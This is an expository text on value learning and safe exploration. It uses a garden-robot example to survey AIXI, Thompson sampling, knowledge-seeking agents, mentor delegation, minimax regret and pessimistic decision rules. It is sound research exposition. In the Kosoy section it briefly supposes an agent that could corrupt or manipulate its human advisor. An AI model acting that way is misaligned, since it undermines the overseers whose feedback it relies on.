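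Incomplete learning can happen in much simpler settings, such as the garden robot's, which has two candidates, three jobs and no noise. With a short list of candidates, it happens only if the surviving candidates agree about the action the robot settles on, as U1 and U2 do about watering. In the linear model, some rivals always agree, because a steeper slope with a lower intercept can predict the same rating for any given positive share. A robot that learns its utility function from a flexible family is therefore more prone to incomplete learning than one that chooses from a short list of quite different candidates, although the short list is more likely to omit the intended utility function.

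The theorem also assumes that all the evidence comes from the agent's own actions. Kaji and colleagues note that outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change the conclusion. The garden robot might get such evidence from a neighbour whose replanted garden the owner also rates, from a storm that digs up part of the lawn, or from an owner who sometimes assigns the job herself. An answer that the robot must give something up to get is a less reliable remedy, because the robot stops asking once an answer is worth less than what it gives up.

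The amount of outside variation matters as well as its source. Suppose the owner chooses a share once a week that differs by 0.5 from the robot's average. Each time, V grows by about 0.25, so after 400 weeks it exceeds 100 and the standard deviation of the robot's belief about the slope is below 0.1. If she continues, V grows without limit and the robot's belief concentrates on the true slope. A single report about a neighbour's garden adds to V only once. It makes the robot's estimate more accurate, but unless the report is free of noise, some uncertainty remains, and the robot again has too little reason to remove it.

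## Ways to keep learning, or to act without an answer

When the garden robot has no reason of its own to replant, its designers can still change the rule it uses to choose, or arrange for evidence to arrive whether or not the robot wants it. If neither works, they can have it choose jobs that do little harm under every remaining candidate utility function.

### Universal agents that stop exploring

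The most general results concern universal agents, which consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It gives each computable environment a positive prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. No computer can run it, but it models a Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power.

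Researchers usually ask whether such an agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment it considers, the value of continuing with its policy approaches the value of the best policy available from its current situation. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can fail to be asymptotically optimal because it eventually stops exploring, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any prior fixed in advance.

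For example, suppose the garden robot can undo a replanting overnight and has a discount factor of 0.9. Replanting is worth −1 until a neighbour repairs a buried pipe, and 1 from then on, but the robot can't see the pipe. It gives probability 1/2 to the neighbour never repairing it, 1/4 to a repair on day 1, 1/8 to a repair on day 2, and so on. The robot replants on day 2 and gets −1. The probability that the neighbour will ever repair the pipe is now 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. This is below 0.286, the threshold we calculated earlier for a worthwhile trial at this discount factor, so the robot waters forever. If the neighbour repairs the pipe on day 3, the robot loses 0.4 a day from then on. Any other prior that gives "never" some probability would only change when the robot gives up, because the probability of a repair still to come would eventually be too small to justify another trial.

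Giving up is correct given the robot's own beliefs, which is why Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behaviour as sometimes suboptimal but "still the most rational one".

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much can depend on the prior. They pick any computable policy, such as watering every day, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it. After the first departure, the reward is 0 forever. While the agent follows the policy, this environment is observationally equivalent to one where departures are harmless, so the agent gets no evidence against it and its probability never falls. They can choose a prior, which they call dogmatic, under which that probability stays at 0.91. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the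 expected reward from any departure is then at most 0.09, and the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 from it.

### Thompson sampling

An agent can escape this by acting on a random draw from its beliefs instead of their average. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment, updates its beliefs and draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent follows each draw for long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the first 29 days cover 95 per cent. The agent therefore follows each policy long enough to collect rewards that take several days to arrive.

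This agent is provably asymptotically optimal in mean, which means its expected shortfall from the best available value tends to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is one of those the agent considers. There may be infinitely many of these, provided they can be listed.

Suppose for simplicity that the garden robot draws every day. After the failed trial on day 2, about one draw in five will soon be a world where the neighbour has repaired the pipe, so the robot will probably replant again within a week or two. If another trial fails on day 7, the share falls to about one draw in 130. If the neighbour never repairs the pipe, the robot will keep replanting at longer and longer intervals. Its expected loss will tend to zero, but the bad days will never stop. Leike and colleagues use a similar example to show that their agent's value need not converge to the optimum with probability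 one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments*, found an agent whose value does converge in this way in all computable environments, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

We can apply these results to a value learner by treating each candidate utility function as a different environment that issues different ratings. The robot with d = 0.75 and p = 0.4 watered forever when it maximised expected utility. With Thompson sampling, it has a 40 per cent chance each day of drawing U1 and replanting, so it has a 99.4 per cent chance of learning its owner's type within ten days.

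The robot doesn't learn everything about her, because it visits only the states that would be worth visiting under some surviving candidate. Leaving the garden alone isn't the best job under either U1 or U2, so a robot that has narrowed its candidates to those two will never find out whether she has come to hate neglect. This does no harm until the water supply fails and the robot has to choose between neglect and replanting. Thompson sampling also doesn't help if the robot has to pay to see ratings, as Schulze and Evans explained.

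The extra learning can also lose a lot of utility. Suppose watering is worth 0.95 and the robot has 100 planting designs, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. An impatient Bayesian waters every day and loses 5 over 100 days. The Thompson sampler tries about 50 designs before it finds the good one, and loses a full day's utility on each failure. Leike and colleagues give this example in general form.

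If U2 is intended and a bad replanting ruins the garden permanently, the robot with p = 0.5 has an even chance of ruining it on the first day and will almost certainly ruin it eventually. The theorem still holds, because no policy can do better than the robot's once the garden is ruined. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains "hidden treasure". They prove that total regret grows more slowly than time only if the agent can recover most of the lost value by switching to the best policy. This condition is strict when the discount factor is fixed, because the agent never becomes more patient and so the environment must allow faster and faster recovery.

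One response to this problem is to stop the agent from exploring. According to a discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, exploration isn't safe, and "a person or some trusted entity" should do it instead.

### Agents that seek knowledge

An agent could also treat learning as its goal. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed one that explores its world instead of maximising reward. He explained in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that it works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and, for example, watch an untuned television forever.

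*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrects this with an agent that values the expected change in its beliefs about the environment. A screen full of static is unpredictable, but watching it leaves those beliefs unchanged. The paper proves that the agent learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take. This is a stronger guarantee than Thompson sampling provides, and a value learner would need it to identify its utility function from ratings.

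At p = 0.5, only replanting would give the garden robot the one bit that distinguishes U1 from U2, so a knowledge-seeking robot replants, even if the owner might hate the result. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but it does so because it would have nothing more to learn there. It might accept a ruined garden if the garden were full of unfamiliar weeds to learn about. Once it has learned everything, it has no reason to water the lawn, so designers would have to combine it with an agent that pursues utility. Leike and colleagues describe one such combination, BayesExp, which adds phases of pure exploration to an otherwise Bayes-optimal agent.

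### A bonus for information

Information-directed sampling combines the two aims in one score. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply it to an agent that never sees a numerical reward. In each episode the agent produces two trajectories, and a person says which she prefers. It chooses the policy π that maximises

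E[V(π)] + (λ/2) × I(π)

where V(π) is the policy's value, I(π) is the information that the agent expects to gain about the environment, including the reward function, and λ is a number that the designers choose.

Suppose the garden robot could ask its owner about replanting. Asking would leave less time for watering and lower the day's utility from 0.6 to 0.5, but the robot would learn from her truthful answer whether U1 or U2 is intended. A Thompson sampler never asks, because asking isn't the best action under either candidate. With λ/2 = 0.15, p = 0.5 and information measured in bits, watering scores 0.6, replanting scores 0 + 0.15 = 0.15 and asking scores 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the robot asks. With λ/2 = 1 and the same p, a robot that couldn't ask would replant. At p = 0.1 it would water even with λ/2 = 1, because replanting has an expected utility of −0.8 and would provide only 0.47 bits.

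Qi and colleagues prove that over T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, total regret is at most of order H²√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Regret here is averaged over the agent's prior, so the bound guarantees little for an owner whose preferences the designers considered improbable. The proof also assumes that the person's preferences follow the noisily rational formula and that every episode starts from the same state, so a garden ruined in one episode would be restored before the next.

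Their information term counts the numerical rewards along each trajectory as well as the person's answer, although the agent sees only the answer. The bonus can therefore overstate what the agent will learn. If two reward functions predict the same answers, the agent could keep receiving a bonus for information it never gets.

### Experiments on a fixed schedule

Designers can schedule experiments instead of letting the agent decide whether to run them. Suppose they order the robot to replant on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, restoring the lawn afterwards unless its beliefs favour keeping the new garden. This requires ten trials in the first thousand days and twenty in the first million. If the owner gets one rating in ten wrong, ten trials usually leave very little doubt about whether U1 or U2 is intended. If U2 is intended, the ten trials lose 16 in total, an average of 0.016 a day over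 the first thousand days.

Leike and colleagues use this schedule in an example with two options, one always better than the other. The agent's regret grows only with the logarithm of time, but the agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because its value falls short of the optimum by at least a fixed amount on every scheduled day. Designers who care about total losses should probably accept this shortfall.

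The schedule has to bind the robot, or it may keep putting the experiments off, and it must include something that separates the candidates.

If the robot is learning a flexible family of utilities, such as the linear model described earlier, the doubling schedule is too sparse to help much. Twenty trials that each change the replanted share by 0.5 add at most 5 to the precision of the slope. If the slope's standard deviation started at 1, it would still be about 0.4 after a million days. Weekly trials would reduce it much faster, but the total loss would grow in proportion to time.

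No schedule of trials is acceptable if even one bad replanting would be permanent. The designers could schedule questions instead, which is a form of decoupled feedback. Each question loses 0.05, so ten questions over a thousand days lose 0.5. Scheduled questions are especially useful when the robot is overconfident, because it would not have asked them itself.

### Handing risky choices to a mentor

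Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designers already trust. The agent assigns probabilities to world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. At every step it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95 per cent. Its pessimistic policy is the one with the highest worst-case value across these models, and that worst-case value is its pessimistic value.

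The agent decides whether to let the mentor pick the next action by drawing one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculating what the mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor picks if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Suppose the owner is the robot's mentor and all utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by adding 2 and dividing by 3. Watering is then worth 0.867, and replanting is worth 1 under U1 or 0.333 under the other candidate. At p = 0.5 and β = 0.95, both candidates count, so the pessimistic policy is to water. Suppose also that the robot considers the owner equally likely to always replant or always water. One draw in four combines U1 with an owner who replants, which is worth 1, or 0.133 more than watering. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot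 defers to the owner after such a draw with probability 0.067. It therefore defers about once in 60 days.

If she replants and rates the result 1, the robot learns that U1 is the intended utility function. If she waters, it concludes that she always waters, and it never defers to her again. Its probability for U1 then stays at 0.5, because it keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor and doesn't treat her choice as evidence about what she likes. It still does the right job, as long as she knows what she wants.

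Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In their example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2 and the mentor tosses a fair coin, but the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E of limited computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

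1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof imagines a copy of the true world in which all rewards are zero once E happens, and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the true model does, so their relative probability never changes. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the copy into account. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent does something else or defers.

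Cohen and Hutter apply the construction behind the dogmatic prior to safety. Their agent avoids an untried action because evidence can't rule out that it is fatal. The designers don't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor pick every action at first, which would make the true model much more probable before the agent takes over. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that the observed rewards never fall to zero. The agent is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and there is no bound on how long it takes to match the mentor.

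Matching the mentor may not be enough. If the owner would love a new garden but has never thought of having one, she won't replant when the robot defers to her, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't replant either.

### Delegation with limits on loss

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the loss in a narrower setting, where the agent knows the reward function but not how the world responds to its actions. Suppose that in one world, action a earns 1 a day and action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever, while in another world the two actions are swapped. No algorithm can do well in both worlds without an advisor who knows something about which one it is in.

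Kosoy calls an advisor sane if she never enters a trap and takes a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability. At intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis about the world and the advisor, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether a sane advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates the step to her and watches what she does.

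For example, the robot might know that its owner wants a new garden but not whether the soil is healthy or so contaminated that digging would kill everything for good. It starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability. A gardener who knows the answer would replant on one day in five if the soil were healthy and never if it were contaminated. Only watering passes the check, so the robot delegates to her whenever it wants to replant. If she replants once, the robot knows the soil is healthy. If she waters 14 times in a row, the probability of healthy soil falls to 4.2 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the robot then drops that hypothesis and waters from then on. When the soil is healthy, the robot wrongly drops the hypothesis about 4.4 per cent of the time, but it never ruins the garden.

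Kosoy bounds both the agent's regret, as a share of the total possible utility, and the number of delegations. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the agent plan 10,000 times further ahead. For a sufficiently patient agent, this change makes the bound on regret ten times smaller and the bound on delegations only about ten times larger. But having 100 times as many hypotheses makes both bounds more than 1,000 times larger. The results cover only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and designers must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

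A value learner doesn't know the reward function. Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this case with an advisor who knows both the environment and the rewards. A Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead obtains most of the possible value, even if it could corrupt or manipulate the advisor in some states. This result requires a much better advisor. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the optimal action had to be her most likely choice. She must also become more reliable as the planning horizon grows, and avoid corruption as if the agent would do its worst afterwards. Kosoy's essay calls these assumptions "unrealistically strong". The essay also covers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the agent thinks those beliefs are well calibrated, it can do about as well as the policy that is best according to those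 beliefs.

### Minimax regret

If no mentor is available, the robot can look for a job that isn't far from the best under any surviving candidate. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with minimax regret. For each policy f, they find the reward function r and the rival policy g that make f look worst, and then choose the f for which this loss is smallest:

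min_f max_r max_g ( V_r(g) − V_r(f) )

V_r(f) is the value of policy f under reward function r. If the result is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward function that is still possible.

In the garden, watering is the minimax regret choice whatever p is, with a worst regret of 0.4. The robot can lower its worst expected regret by randomising. If it replants with probability q, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − q) under U1 and 1.6q under U2. Both equal 0.32 at q = 0.2. But this is an average over the robot's random choice, and an owner whose utility function is U2 still loses the full 1.6 if the robot happens to replant. Randomising is therefore hard to defend when the damage is permanent.

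Because the rule doesn't use p, errors in the posterior can't affect its choice. But it also gives a candidate with a probability of one in a million as much influence as any other, until someone removes that candidate from the list. The choice also depends on how the designers scale the candidates. If they multiply every number in U1 by 5, watering has a regret of 2 and the rule selects replanting.

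Regan and Boutilier also use regret to choose questions. They ask whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least the midpoint of its current bounds. Suppose the robot knows that watering is worth 0.6 and that replanting is worth between −1 and 1. It asks whether replanting is worth at least 0. If the owner says no, watering is best and the robot can stop. If she says yes, it asks about 0.5, and after another yes, about 0.75. A third yes shows that replanting is best, although its value could still be anything from 0.75 to 1.

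One method asks about the reward with the widest bounds. Another first weights each width by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that could outperform it by the most, would collect that reward. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the weighted method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty about the rewards, measured as the total width of the bounds. Asking about the widest bounds left only 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly. In a simulated computing centre with 900 combinations of state and action, the weighted method brought regret almost to zero after asking about 12 per cent of them.

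Designers can therefore know that a plan is good without knowing most of the utility function. Like the halving method, this depends on error-free answers. People may also confuse an immediate reward with its long-run value, a problem Regan and Boutilier leave for later work. Exact calculation was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent.

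### Pessimism over the surviving candidates

A pessimistic agent compares actions by their worst utility instead of their worst regret. It also chooses watering when the candidates are U1 and U2, but the two rules can disagree, for example when the candidates are U1 and a function that assigns low utility to every outcome.

| Job | Utility under U1 | Utility for the grumbler | Worst utility | Worst regret |
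| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leave alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Replant | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pessimist leaves the garden alone, risking a loss of 0.8 under U1 to gain 0.1 if the owner is a grumbler. Minimax regret selects replanting instead. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy only when another would have done better under the same reward function.

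Designers can soften pessimism by ignoring improbable candidates, as Cohen and Hutter do, or by averaging over the worst cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in a chosen share of cases, taken from the worst end, such as the worst 20 per cent. At p = 0.9, half of those cases for replanting are worth −1 and half are worth 1, so its CVaR is 0 and the robot waters. The table compares the rules on the last day, when the robot has nobody to ask.

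| Rule | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.98 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | Water | Replant | Replant |
| CVaR, worst 20 per cent | Water | Water | Replant |
| Pessimism, β = 0.95 | Water | Water | Replant |
| Pessimism over both candidates | Water | Water | Water |
| Minimax regret, no randomising | Water | Water | Water |

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) makes such rules usable on larger problems. The method estimates a posterior over reward functions from demonstrations, in tasks that include two Atari games seen as raw pixels. It uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next demonstration and to find risk-averse policies. But CVaR depends on p, so it protects less well than minimax regret when the posterior is wrong.

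### What caution gives up

The main objection to caution is that it gives up value and may keep the agent from learning this. For example, the robot waters forever for an owner who would love a new garden. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Pessimism can even prevent safe learning. Suppose getting a truthful answer about replanting lowers the robot's utility by 0.05. In the pessimist's worst case, U2, the robot would have watered anyway, so asking would only lower its utility. So it doesn't ask, however many days are left. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by letting a random draw from the agent's beliefs, instead of its worst case, trigger the request for help. They can therefore reply that pessimism "is not crippling", but they guarantee only that the agent will reach the mentor's level of performance.

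Minimax regret is less of an obstacle to learning if the robot applies it to whole plans. Over ten days, as we calculated earlier, watering every day has a worst-case regret of 4, and a single trial of replanting has 1.6, so a robot that can undo the trial tries replanting. It does this whenever more than four days remain. A pessimist instead compares worst-case totals, which are 6 for watering every day and 4.4 for trying replanting, so it never tries. If a robot using minimax regret can ask, it does so even at p = 0.98, where the expected-utility maximiser replanted without asking, because asking has a worst-case regret of only 0.05.

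When a bad replanting is permanent, the same calculation favours caution. If a ruined garden is worth −1 on each of the ten days, the worst regret is 16 for trying and 4 for watering. With nobody to ask and no mentor, the robot waters and may lose up to 0.4 a day. The designers can calculate that limit before the season starts and decide whether to pay for a way for the robot to ask.
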